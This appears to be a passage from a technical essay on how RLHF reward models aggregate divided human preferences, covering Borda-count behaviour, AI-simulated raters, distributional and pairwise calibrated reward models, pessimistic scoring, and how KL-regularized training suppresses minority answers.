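(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is about 2.5 for s = 5. If nothing ties the policy to its reference model, the guarantee for RLHF is worse than this, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the bound, or 6.4 here. With a limit on the KL divergence, its distortion can grow exponentially with s. The scores fit best on the pairs that raters saw most often, and the limit may leave the policy choosing among answers that they seldom compared with each other.

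Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the limit on divergence. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy, without using scores. But it doesn't particularly protect minorities. According to Halpern and colleagues, without the limit it always gives the answer that beats every other by majority, if there is one. So if A and B are the only choices on the contested pair, it always gives A.

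These are worst cases over all possible populations, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much a typical reward model loses. But they show that part of the loss comes from the data, and a better training method can't remove that part.

Slightly richer data might help. Halpern's survey notes that with one comparison per person, we can't distinguish a population where nobody cares from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. This is a reason to record which votes came from the same rater.

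Response times are another possible source. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard psychological model in which people decide faster when they care more. If everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, choices and times together reveal the average preference, even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. In 13,793 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, the method's estimates had a similarity of about 0.998 to the average of the 98 participants' preferences, slightly better than the 0.993 to 0.994 from choices alone, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Echenique and colleagues didn't test the method on chatbot answers, where reading speed and answer length would also affect the times. It wouldn't help with a simulator's choices, because a simulator's response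 time depends on its hardware and the length of its output.

### An electorate of one

None of these theorems is about simulators, so applying them to one is an inference. The hidden context z varies from rater to rater when people label the pairs, but it is nearly constant when a simulator does, because every label comes from the same model with the same prompt, apart from an occasional stray verdict. The Borda theorem holds for any distribution of contexts, so the reward model still ranks answers by Borda count, but with the simulator as the only voter, that ranking is the simulator's own.

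If A and B are the only answers, A wins the contested pair whether people or the simulator supply the labels. The only information the simulator's labels leave out is that 40 people prefer B.

With answer C in the data, the winner can change even if the simulator picks the majority's choice in every pair. Suppose it picks A over B, A over C and B over C, each 98 times in 100.

| Answer | Borda count from people's votes | Borda count from the simulator's verdicts |
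|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 98% |
| B | 65% | 50% |
| C | 25% | 2% |

B wins with people's votes but A wins with the simulator's, and A's margin over B rises from −0.15 to about 3.2. The simulator would still score perfectly on an audit that compared only majority verdicts. Whether A is the better winner depends on utilities that nobody has measured. In Siththaranjan's counterexample, A has the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B). But if the 40 people who rank A last found it deeply offensive, A could have the lowest average utility, and the rankings would be the same.

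A simulator may also side with the minority. In the college-aid example, it might reason like a conscientious school counselor and prefer showing the grant information 98 times in 100, overruling four users in five. The resulting policy would be more useful than one trained on real votes if the low-income students gain 20 units, but less useful if they gain 2. The developer can't determine which gain is correct from the simulator's choices or the users' votes.

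Developers can add voters to the Borda count by supplying more contexts. For one experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues wrote two prompts for GPT-3.5. It labeled some comparisons by which answer was more helpful and others by which was more harmful, so the data had two contexts.

Voting theorists would call a fixed electorate of one a dictatorship. They also study random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and adopts that voter's choice. The 2026 paper *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses it as its main example of a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. On the contested pair, random dictatorship would choose A 60% of the time and B, the minority's choice, 40%. With the simulator's verdicts, the figures would be 98% and 2%.

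### Can majority or Borda rule justify the result?

A developer might reply, with good reason, that every reward model has to settle disagreements somehow, and that majority rule and the Borda count are respectable ways to do it. The Borda count favors answers that are broadly acceptable over ones with strong but narrow support. It also doesn't compare how strongly different people feel, so a small group can't win by claiming enormous stakes.

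Critics object that the Borda count rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that it may help explain why some models feel like "the safe average", even apart from the effects of explicit safety training. The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. In the example with three answers, the 60 people who favor A could make it win by pretending to prefer C to B.

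Many developers already take the majority vote on each pair of answers and train on the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Under Copeland's rule, A beats B and C. But majorities can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and then no set of scores can match all three results. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. That can't be true of every population, since cycles don't occur when voters differ only in their position on a left-right scale and prefer whatever is closest to them.

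Developers can choose other rules, and *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes loss functions that correspond to different voting rules. Siththaranjan's team show that the Borda, Copeland and maximin rules (maximin judges an answer by its worst head-to-head result) need only the share of people who prefer each answer in each pair. A developer who records those shares can switch between these rules later without collecting new votes. Proportional rules would give groups influence in line with their size, which is the aim of *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025). Changing the training method doesn't by itself settle whose preferences should count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about DPO, which has the same aggregation problem.

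All of these rules take votes as input. The case for Borda or majority rule is that it treats each person's vote equally, but the simulator's labels contain no votes from people. The choice of rule also hardly matters with these labels, because when almost every label reflects a single ranking, Borda, Copeland, maximin and Nash learning all pick the answer the simulator ranks first.

The defense is stronger if the simulator reliably chooses the answer most people prefer. Training on its choices would then approximate Copeland's rule at a fraction of the cost, which could be reasonable for questions of style. But only human votes can show whether the simulator is that reliable, and the results on policy choices in Chile are discouraging.

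The developer could also ask the simulator to consider everyone affected and weigh their interests. The simulator would then do the aggregation itself, with weights nobody chose. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested three recent models as judges of travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content, for example by discussing the travelers in a different order. For medium- and high-quality plans for groups of eight, the scores varied 2.6 times as much across these rewrites as across exact repeats.

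Shifting weights caused only part of this. When one of the models, Gemini-3-Flash, output a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveler, changes in the weights explained 2% to 7% of the variance in its overall scores. These changes mattered most when some travelers were much happier with the plan than others. The variance across rewrites was 58% higher for groups of eight than for pairs when the model set the weights, and 20% higher when the researchers gave every traveler the same weight.

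## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The range should be wide for an answer that some people love and others hate, and narrow for one that everyone rates alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that ordinary reward models rank answers by the Borda count, and proposed distributional models as a way to find where hidden context affects the votes. However, these models still learn from comparisons, which give limited information about how wide the range should be.

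### Two forms of distributional preference learning

The mean-and-variance form describes each answer's scores with a bell curve. The network outputs the mean of the curve and its standard deviation, here called the spread. The predicted share for A is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn independently from B's:

p = Φ(gap / combined spread)

The gap is A's mean minus B's mean, and the combined spread is the square root of the sum of the two squared spreads. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. When A wins in the data, the loss is −ln(p). If every answer had the same spread, the model would behave almost exactly like a Bradley-Terry model.

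The categorical form replaces the bell curve with a fixed list of evenly spaced scores, and the network outputs a probability for each. The loss for a win by A is

loss = −ln(P(A's score is higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal))

This form can represent an answer with many high scores, many low ones and none in between. Suppose that on the contested pair, 60 people give A a high score and 40 give it a low one, while B gets the reverse. If we draw one score for each answer independently, A is ahead 36% of the time and the two tie 48% of the time. Counting half of the ties for A gives a predicted share of 60%, which is correct.

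Siththaranjan's team also define a measure for a whole dataset, the explained variance, which is the variance of the answers' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average squared spread. A value of 1 means the text of an answer fully determines its score, and lower values mean hidden context matters more. In their experiment with invented utilities, the distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to the answers whose utility depended on the context.

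### The 2023 case study

For a test on real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters had followed two different instructions. Half the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half record which was more harmless. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the instruction behind each comparison, so the instruction is hidden context that the researchers can identify.

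The mean-and-variance model had an explained variance of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on the combined data. The categorical model's corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models therefore detected the mixture without any information about the instructions. But their values differ on the same data, so a developer who got 0.63 from one dataset couldn't tell from that number alone whether the dataset mixed two instructions.

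The researchers then checked how often each model scored an unsafe answer above a safe one. They scored the distributional models' answers in two ways, by the mean and by the 0.01 quantile, the score that an answer exceeds with 99% probability. For a bell curve, this quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the unsafe answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
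|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, by the 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by the 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best-known result compares two different kinds of model. The single-score model preferred unsafe answers 25.1% of the time, and the categorical model did so 13.4% of the time when scored by a low quantile. Scoring the categorical model by the low quantile instead of the mean lowered its rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing helpfulness accuracy. When scored by the mean, both distributional models preferred unsafe answers more often than the single-score model did, so the improvement came from using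 the low quantile, and predicting a distribution didn't help on its own.

Unsafe answers ranked lower under this rule because their scores differed widely between the two instructions, and a wide distribution has a low 0.01 quantile. The conflict was also about as clear as hidden context gets, since there were two written instructions and each applied to half the data. A 60/40 split over what children owe their parents would probably widen the predicted distribution less.

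### What a 60% share leaves open

A 60 to 40 vote requires the gap to be 0.25 times the combined spread. A gap of 0.25 with a spread of 1 fits, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. The first case describes people who hardly care which answer they get and are tipped one way or the other by small differences, while the second describes people with strong and opposed views.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) state in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every mean, does not change the predicted shares. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the scaling problem only because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

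In the two running examples, the agreed pair, at 98%, needs a gap of 2.05 times the combined spread. One model could give both pairs a combined spread of 1, with a gap of 0.25 for the contested pair and 2.05 for the agreed pair. Another could give both pairs a gap of 2.05, with a combined spread of 8.1 for the contested pair and 1 for the agreed pair. Both models fit the votes perfectly, but an auditor could use the spread to find the contested pair only in the second model.

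Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the data allow a different scale for every prompt. In practice the shared network learns some scale, for reasons that have little to do with how people feel. The data don't fix the explained variance either. Scaling the whole model by one number leaves it unchanged, but shifting the means for one prompt relative to those for another changes it, and no comparison prevents such a shift.

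A single pair also can't show which answer is divisive. In the categorical form, A could get a top score from 60% of people and a bottom score from 40%, with B always in the middle. Or A could always be in the middle, with B at the bottom for 60% and at the top for 40%. The predicted share preferring A is 60% either way. Comparisons with other answers to the same prompt would help, but a count of unknowns suggests that at least four answers are needed. Three answers give only three shares, which is fewer than the four unknown means and spreads that remain after fixing the scale and zero point. MultiPref has fewer than two pairs per prompt.

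### How ties, strength ratings and anchors help

Raters can supply the missing scale if they can report how strongly they prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues treat a difference in scores of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Because these cutoffs set the scale, the two fits to the contested pair predict very different ratings.

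| Rating | Gap 0.25, spread 1 | Gap 2.5, spread 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 11% | 54% |
| A slightly better | 30% | 4% |
| Tie | 37% | 4% |
| B slightly better | 19% | 4% |
| B significantly better | 4% | 34% |

Ratings from a hundred people would show which description is right. The method assumes that "significantly better" means about the same to everyone, so a rater who uses strong words freely will appear to have strong views.

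Fang's team add information about single answers instead. They call it an anchor, and it states whether an answer's score lies above a fixed threshold. Two thresholds are enough to recover both numbers. Let z1 and z2 be the values at which Φ equals the shares of scores above the lower and the upper threshold. Then

spread = (upper threshold − lower threshold) / (z1 − z2)

mean = lower threshold + spread × z1

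Suppose the thresholds are −1 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 98% of people find an answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is 1 and its spread is about 1. If only 70% find it acceptable and 50% find it good, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 3.8. People disagree more about the second answer, which the comparisons alone might never have shown. Fang and colleagues also prove that the accuracy of the estimates depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so collecting many comparisons can't make up for having few anchors.

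Existing datasets seldom include the anchors, so Fang and colleagues took scores from another reward model or from two DeepSeek models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. Each answer then has one label from one outside model, in effect bad, normal or good. The proof assumes that the anchors and the votes reflect the same distribution of utilities, but a single judge's label doesn't capture the 30% of people who find an answer unacceptable. The spread that the reward model learns may therefore partly reflect how much the judge's labels vary between similar answers.

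The anchored models predicted preferences better on RewardBench, a standard test. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, accuracy was 71.7% for Bradley-Terry with soft labels, 73.2% for the mean-and-variance model without anchors, and 78.4% to 82.1% with anchors. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the version with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. The anchors also include the outside model's opinion of each answer, which the single-score baselines lacked, so some of the gain may come from that opinion rather than from settling the scale of the scores.

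Means and spreads were strongly correlated without anchors and much less so with them. This counts in favor of the theory, because we'd expect it if the network couldn't separate the two without anchors. It doesn't tell us whether the separated spread matches disagreement among people, since nobody compared the spread with people's votes answer by answer.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), like *Diverging Preferences*, has a categorical model that could use such labels. Its network predicts probabilities for a list of ratings, and further training with labels of good, normal or bad moves an answer's probabilities into the matching part of the scale. If 60 people find an answer good and 40 find it bad, a single "good" label would move probability away from the low ratings that represent the 40. Such labels can reveal disagreement only if they come from several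 people per answer, or at least from different people across similar answers.

### Detecting divisive pairs of chatbot answers

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a fair test, because they trained distributional models on every rater's vote and checked whether they could identify the pairs that strongly divided people. Their mean-and-variance model learns the full distribution of ratings for each pair, from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", using the cutoffs described above. It also drops the assumption that the two answers' scores are independent. People tend to rate similar answers alike, so during training the model treats the scores as correlated, with a stronger correlation when more raters called the pair a tie.

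For HelpSteer2, the researchers also trained a classifier that predicts what share of raters will give each score from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive when it gives high probabilities to both 1 and 5. With the mean-and-variance models, a pair counts as divisive when the spread is large relative to the gap between the means. The researchers tuned the weight on the spread with 500 separate examples.

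The table gives each model's accuracy on individual votes and its AUROC for detecting strong divergence, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, full vote distribution | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
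| Five-score classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Training on the full distribution raised detection AUROC to between 0.58 and 0.65 and kept accuracy close to that of a single-score model. Two much larger single-score models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored lower, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

The original method, shown in the second row, barely predicted which answer people would choose on these data. This is consistent with the scaling problem, because its loss ignores ties and strength of preference, which supply the unit. But the improved model also treats correlation differently, so the comparison can't show which change improved the predictions.

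An AUROC of 0.65 is modest. Suppose 15 pairs in every 100 are strongly divisive, and the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for divisive pairs and one for the rest. An auditor who flagged the 15 most suspicious pairs would catch about 4 of the divisive ones, compared with about 2 if the flags were random. The detector could therefore help auditors find more divisive pairs with the same number of human votes, but it is far too inaccurate to replace those votes.

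Zhang's team found a use that needs only the extreme cases. They ran the classifier on answers from five leading models to the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted divisiveness. In 21 of them, some models had complied with a request and others had refused. Another 8 were open to more than one reading. The benchmark's own judge preferred the complying answer in every one of the 21. (They don't report how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark, so we can't say how much the classifier improved on picking at random.)

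### A set of reward functions that divides as people do

One could also replace the spread around each answer with several complete reward functions, each with its own ranking. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training such a set to match how people's preferences divide. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A.

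Five equally weighted functions come close to this on the running examples. On the contested pair, three score A higher and two score B higher, so A's share is 60%. On the agreed pair, all five score A higher, so its share is 100%. The average squared error over the two pairs is 0.0002, compared with 0.08 for a single function that scores A higher on both.

Only the order of the scores counts here, so the unknown scale does no harm, but there is a different ambiguity. Suppose another prompt also divides people 60 to 40. The two majorities might consist of the same 60 people, or they might share only 20. These cases have different calibrated sets, but they can't be distinguished from anonymous shares alone. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any set that matches the shares, and a developer shouldn't assume that a function in that set represents a real group.

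Matching the shares for every pair of answers doesn't guarantee a match when people choose among three or more, either. In the earlier example with three answers, 10 people put C first. Suppose instead that 50 people rank the answers A, B, C, another 10 rank them A, C, B, and 40 rank them B, C, A. All three pairwise shares stay the same, but now nobody puts C first.

#### What the theorems promise

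A perfectly calibrated set of reward functions always exists, because a developer could in principle give every person their own. Halpern's team prove that finding one is computationally intractable (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with every share known. Approximate calibration needs few functions. If k people drawn at random each supply one, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions suffice for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, whether the population has a thousand people or a billion. This result proves that a good small set exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

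Another theorem covers the case where one of the functions might represent an extreme view. It bounds the total weight of functions that disagree with people far more often than the best single function does, and shows that a developer can remove them with a limited loss of calibration. The bound is most useful where people mostly agree. If every question divides people 60 to 40, even the best function disagrees with 40% of votes. A rate far higher than that soon exceeds 100%, which no function can reach, so the theorem rules out almost nothing.

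The measured error also includes noise from having few raters. With four raters per pair, even a perfect set would have a squared error of about 0.06 on pairs like the contested one. An auditor should subtract this amount before judging a set, or compare sets only on the same votes.

#### Fitting the set to votes

The practical method builds the set one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model on the human shares as soft labels, with a squared-error loss.
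2. Calculate, for every pair, the human share minus the share that the current set gives.
3. Train a new reward model on these remaining errors, starting from the same language model as the first.
4. Add it to the set, and choose all the weights again to minimize the squared error.
5. Repeat until the error on separate validation data stops falling.

If the first function prefers A on both running examples, the remaining error is 40 points on the contested pair and 2 points on the agreed pair. The next function can therefore reduce the error most on the contested pair. A function that prefers B on the contested pair and A on the agreed pair, with a weight of 40%, would remove almost all the error.

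Halpern and colleagues built sets of eight functions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets. On held-out prompts, sets of two to four functions had a lower squared error than a single function could achieve even if it always picked the majority's answer. The gains tapered off at around six functions.

That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because a single function in this comparison can only predict 0% or 100%, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels can also predict values in between. Even a set that always answers 50%, such as any function paired with its exact opposite, has a lower average squared error than the benchmark whenever the majority's average share is below 75%. That share was 63% for MultiPref and 74% for HelpSteer2, so a set could beat the benchmark on both without identifying which pairs divide people. The other two datasets, PersonalLLM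 at 76% and a set of about 3,200 comparisons of Reddit summaries at 84%, provide better evidence. But PersonalLLM's labels are calculated from the scores of ten models, so only the Reddit results show that the method learned something about human votes that a constant guess would miss.

Halpern's team had each function rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. For three of the datasets, the prompts came from the value-laden and controversial conversations in PRISM. The rankings clearly differed between functions, though they differed least for the summaries. Nobody voted on any of the answers, so we don't know whether the functions differ in the ways that people do.

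### Disagreement, missing data and pessimistic scores

A spread of scores can also mean that the reward model hasn't seen enough data. Siththaranjan and colleagues say explicitly that their spread is different and would remain even with unlimited comparisons. Ten Bradley-Terry models trained on plenty of votes about the contested pair would agree closely on the margin between the two answers, even though people disagree about which is better.

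A model's uncertainty and disagreement between annotators are easy to confuse because the same predicted distribution can represent either. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets the variance of its predicted ratings as a measure of the model's confidence, and presents distributions with several peaks as a way to capture disagreement between annotators. An auditor who sees a wide distribution needs to know whether it reflects the model's uncertainty or the annotators' disagreement.

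The distinction matters most when a developer lowers the scores of answers with a wide spread. The usual reason for this pessimism is that a policy in training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, and uncertain scores are more likely to be overrated. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a general rule for it:

pessimistic score = −β × ln(average of exp(−score / β))

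When β is very large, this is the mean score. As β approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score in the distribution. For a bell curve, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β). The derivation uses the same β as the KL penalty for simplicity, though a developer could set the two separately.

The paper's example is a set of ten reward models, eight of which give a suspicious answer a high score and two a low one. If the eight high scores are mistaken, it makes sense to rely on the two low ones. But a pairwise calibrated set could split the same way on a good answer because two in ten people dislike it. Relying on the low scores would then give that minority something close to a veto.

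A rule that protects a minority who object to an answer can still fail a minority who need it. In the college-aid example, showing the grant information gains 20 units for a fifth of the users and loses 1 for the rest, so it averages 3.2, compared with 0 for leaving it out. But the variance for showing it is about 71, so with β at 10 the bell-curve version scores it −0.3 and the policy would leave it out. Nearly all of that variance comes from how much the information helps the low-income students, so a penalty on variance treats a large benefit to a few people as a risk.

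In this example, the general rule penalizes the information less than the bell-curve version does, because it gives more weight to low scores than to high ones. With β at 10, it gives the information a score of 0.9. The score turns negative only when β falls below about 4.5, compared with 11 for the bell-curve version. As β approaches zero, only the lowest score counts, so the majority's mild annoyance outweighs everything the minority would gain.

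On a contested question, the highest-scoring answer may be one that nobody much likes. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to 60 people and −1 to the other 40, B is worth −1 to the 60 and 1 to the 40, and a noncommittal answer C is worth 0 to everyone. The averages are 0.2 for A, −0.2 for B and 0 for C. With β at 1, the pessimistic scores are −0.27, −0.58 and 0, so C now scores higher than both the majority's favorite and the minority's. Some developers would welcome that result, but it is a choice about whose reactions count, and a developer who adopts the penalty to stop a policy from exploiting errors may make that choice by accident.

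A closely related derivation in the same paper adds the spread term instead of subtracting it, so the mathematics doesn't determine which to do. Adding it is right for a developer who treats the reward as evidence and isn't worried about exploitation.

The unknown scale also makes a variance penalty unreliable. If every mean and spread is ten times larger, the gaps between means grow tenfold but the penalty grows a hundredfold, which can reverse a ranking even though the predicted shares haven't changed. A low quantile keeps the answers to a prompt in the same order, because means and spreads enter it in the same units. Quantiles are therefore safer for a model without anchors.

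There is some evidence that pessimism selects better answers on average. Fang and colleagues used their anchored models to choose the best of several answers to each of 500 prompts, and using lower quantiles led to choices that a separate reward model rated higher. Those ratings can confirm that the penalty removed overrated answers, but because the separate model gives each answer only one score, they can't show what a minority lost. The 2023 case study doesn't show this either, since its hidden context was a labeling instruction and not a group of people.

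### What happens when the labels never contained the minority

All of these methods can learn about disagreement only from their labels, and the simulator labels both the contested pair and the agreed pair 98%. A mean-and-variance model fits that label on both pairs with a gap of 2.05 times the combined spread. A gap of 20.5 with a spread of 10 would fit equally well, so a wide predicted spread wouldn't show that the model had detected the missing 40 people. The same is true of a categorical model. In a calibrated set of 50 functions, 49 would score A higher and one would score B higher on both the question about parents and the question about temperature, and the set would pass its own calibration test perfectly.

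Asking the simulator for ties, strength ratings or anchors helps only if its answers differ between the two pairs. If it rates A significantly better in both, the extra labels set the scale of a distribution that still leaves out the same people. Anchors from a second language model add another opinion, but that opinion is correlated with the simulator's, as opinions are in panels of model judges.

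Combining human and simulated labels is more promising. A developer could collect human votes, with ties and strength ratings, on a sample that includes many value questions, then train the spread on those votes alone and the mean on the simulator's labels. The learned spread could then generalize to similar questions that nobody voted on. None of the experiments above tried this. Detection was 0.65 or below even when every training label came from people, so the developer would still need fresh votes to check the result.

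## What optimization does to answers on divisive prompts

Users see only the answers of a policy trained on a reward model's margins, and that training usually exaggerates the margins. On the contested pair, even a margin that exactly matches the split in human preferences can produce a policy that almost never gives the minority's answer.

### The policy that training aims for

The policy that best balances the reward against the KL penalty, whose weight is β, has a known formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of giving answer y to a prompt, and ref(y) for the reference model's. For that prompt, training maximizes

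sum of π(y) × reward(y) − β × sum of π(y) × ln(π(y) / ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. The probabilities must add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. At the best policy no such trade helps, which means that the derivative with respect to π(y) is the same constant for every answer:

reward(y) − β × (ln(π(y) / ref(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

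π(y) = ref(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

odds of A over B = reference odds × exp(margin / β)

Real training runs stop before they reach this policy, so the formula describes where they are heading.

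Suppose the reference model answers the question about parents with A half the time and B the other half. The exponential of a margin equals the odds in the label the margin was learned from, which are 1.5 for the human share (60/40) and 49 for the simulator's certainty (98/2). Dividing the margin by β raises those odds to the power 1/β.

| β | How often the policy gives B, accurate margin (0.41) | How often the policy gives B, simulator's margin (3.89) |
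|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 1 in 80 quadrillion |
| 0.01 | 1 in 400 quadrillion | 1 in 10^169 |

At a β of 1, the policy reproduces its labels, whether they are right or wrong. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, a policy trained on perfect human labels gives A 98.3% of the time, about as one-sided as a policy trained on the simulator's labels at a β of 1. Either false consensus or a weak penalty is enough to nearly eliminate the minority's answer, so restoring it requires fixing both.

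The same thing happens with more than two answers. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the scores match those shares, the reference model is equally likely to give each answer, and β is 0.1, then the optimized model recommends a higher minimum wage in all but about 4 in 100,000 answers.

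When β is very small, the policy mostly gives whichever answer is ahead, almost regardless of the size of the majority. At β = 0.01, an answer that 51% of people prefer gets 98% of the policy's output. A simulator therefore does the most damage when it favors the minority's answer, because it can turn a policy that nearly always gives the majority's answer into one that almost never does.

### Rescaled rewards and lopsided reference models

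The formula depends only on the ratio of the margin to β. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who rescales the rewards before training also changes the strength of the penalty. A β of 0.1 can be a strong penalty in one project and a weak one in another, so an auditor also needs to know the scale of the scores.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) points out that β could therefore correct an overconfident reward model. In our example, a β of 9.6 would cancel the simulator's exaggeration and restore the 60/40 split on the contested pair. But like rescaling the labels, this can't treat the two pairs differently. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability, the policy would give the wrong temperature 40% of the time.

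A good reference model makes this less of a problem. If it already gives the right temperature 99% of the time, the policy at a β of 9.6 does so 99.3% of the time and still splits 60/40 on the duty to parents. But at that β, the policy learns very little from the reward on any prompt. *ARMOR* (2026) calls even a β of 1 extreme, and reports that such a penalty keeps training stable only by preventing the exploration that would improve the policy.

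The reference model can also cause the imbalance. Suppose it argues against the duty to parents nine times as often as for it. With accurate labels and a β of 1, the policy gives A only 14% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. With a β of 0.1, the policy gives A 87% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues consider this the main flaw in the standard method. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a policy virtually disregards minority preferences. When they sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under the reference model, one was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect length is part of the reason, since longer texts are usually less probable. Their comparison doesn't show that reference models favor one view over another, though, because two essays defending the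 same view can also differ enormously in probability. The relevant measure for a divisive prompt is how often the model defends each view, in any wording.

### Why the penalty doesn't prevent collapse

The policy can drop half of the reference model's answers even though the penalty is supposed to keep it near the reference model. Moving from an even split to always giving A raises the average reward on the contested pair by 0.20, which is half the accurate margin. It also raises the divergence from 0 to ln 2, or 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, which is less than the gain in reward, so dropping B improves the objective. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.69, which exceeds the gain.

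The divergence stays this low because it averages over the answers the policy gives, so B contributes nothing once the policy stops giving it. As *ARMOR* explains, this direction of the KL divergence penalizes a policy for producing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not for leaving out text that the reference model would produce. If the divergence averaged over the reference model's answers instead, it would become infinite as soon as B disappeared.

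Researchers blame different parts of the objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single answer to reward maximization, which the KL penalty opposes. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) supports this with a proof that policies trained with REINFORCE or GRPO, two common algorithms, end up giving a single answer if there is no penalty and the training steps are small enough. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without a penalty. With a penalty, the policy keeps some of its diversity if the original model was reasonably capable, but becomes less accurate on its training tasks.

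Slocum's team blame the penalty. They argue that a single weight, β, controls both how close the text stays to the reference model and how varied the answers remain, so a β small enough to let the policy learn is too small to preserve variety. I don't think these accounts conflict. Slocum and colleagues compare the policy with the population's preferences, while the others compare it with a policy trained without any penalty. A weak penalty can preserve more variety than no penalty and still remove almost all the answers that a 40% minority prefers.

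*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network can't represent every possible policy. If it can't represent the ideal one, a small β favours whichever policy it can represent that gets the most reward, however far that policy is from the original model. The formula may therefore understate the loss of variety, although this is a qualitative prediction.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. It concludes that the policy can't collapse, but a nonzero probability can be as small as 1 in 80 quadrillion, so the policy can still put almost all of its probability on one answer.

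### Matching the policy to the preferences

Xiao and colleagues asked what penalty would make a policy's answers match the reward model's preferences exactly. Apart from terms that don't affect the result, only one works. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the answers are. The best policy is then

π(y) = exp(reward(y)) / Z

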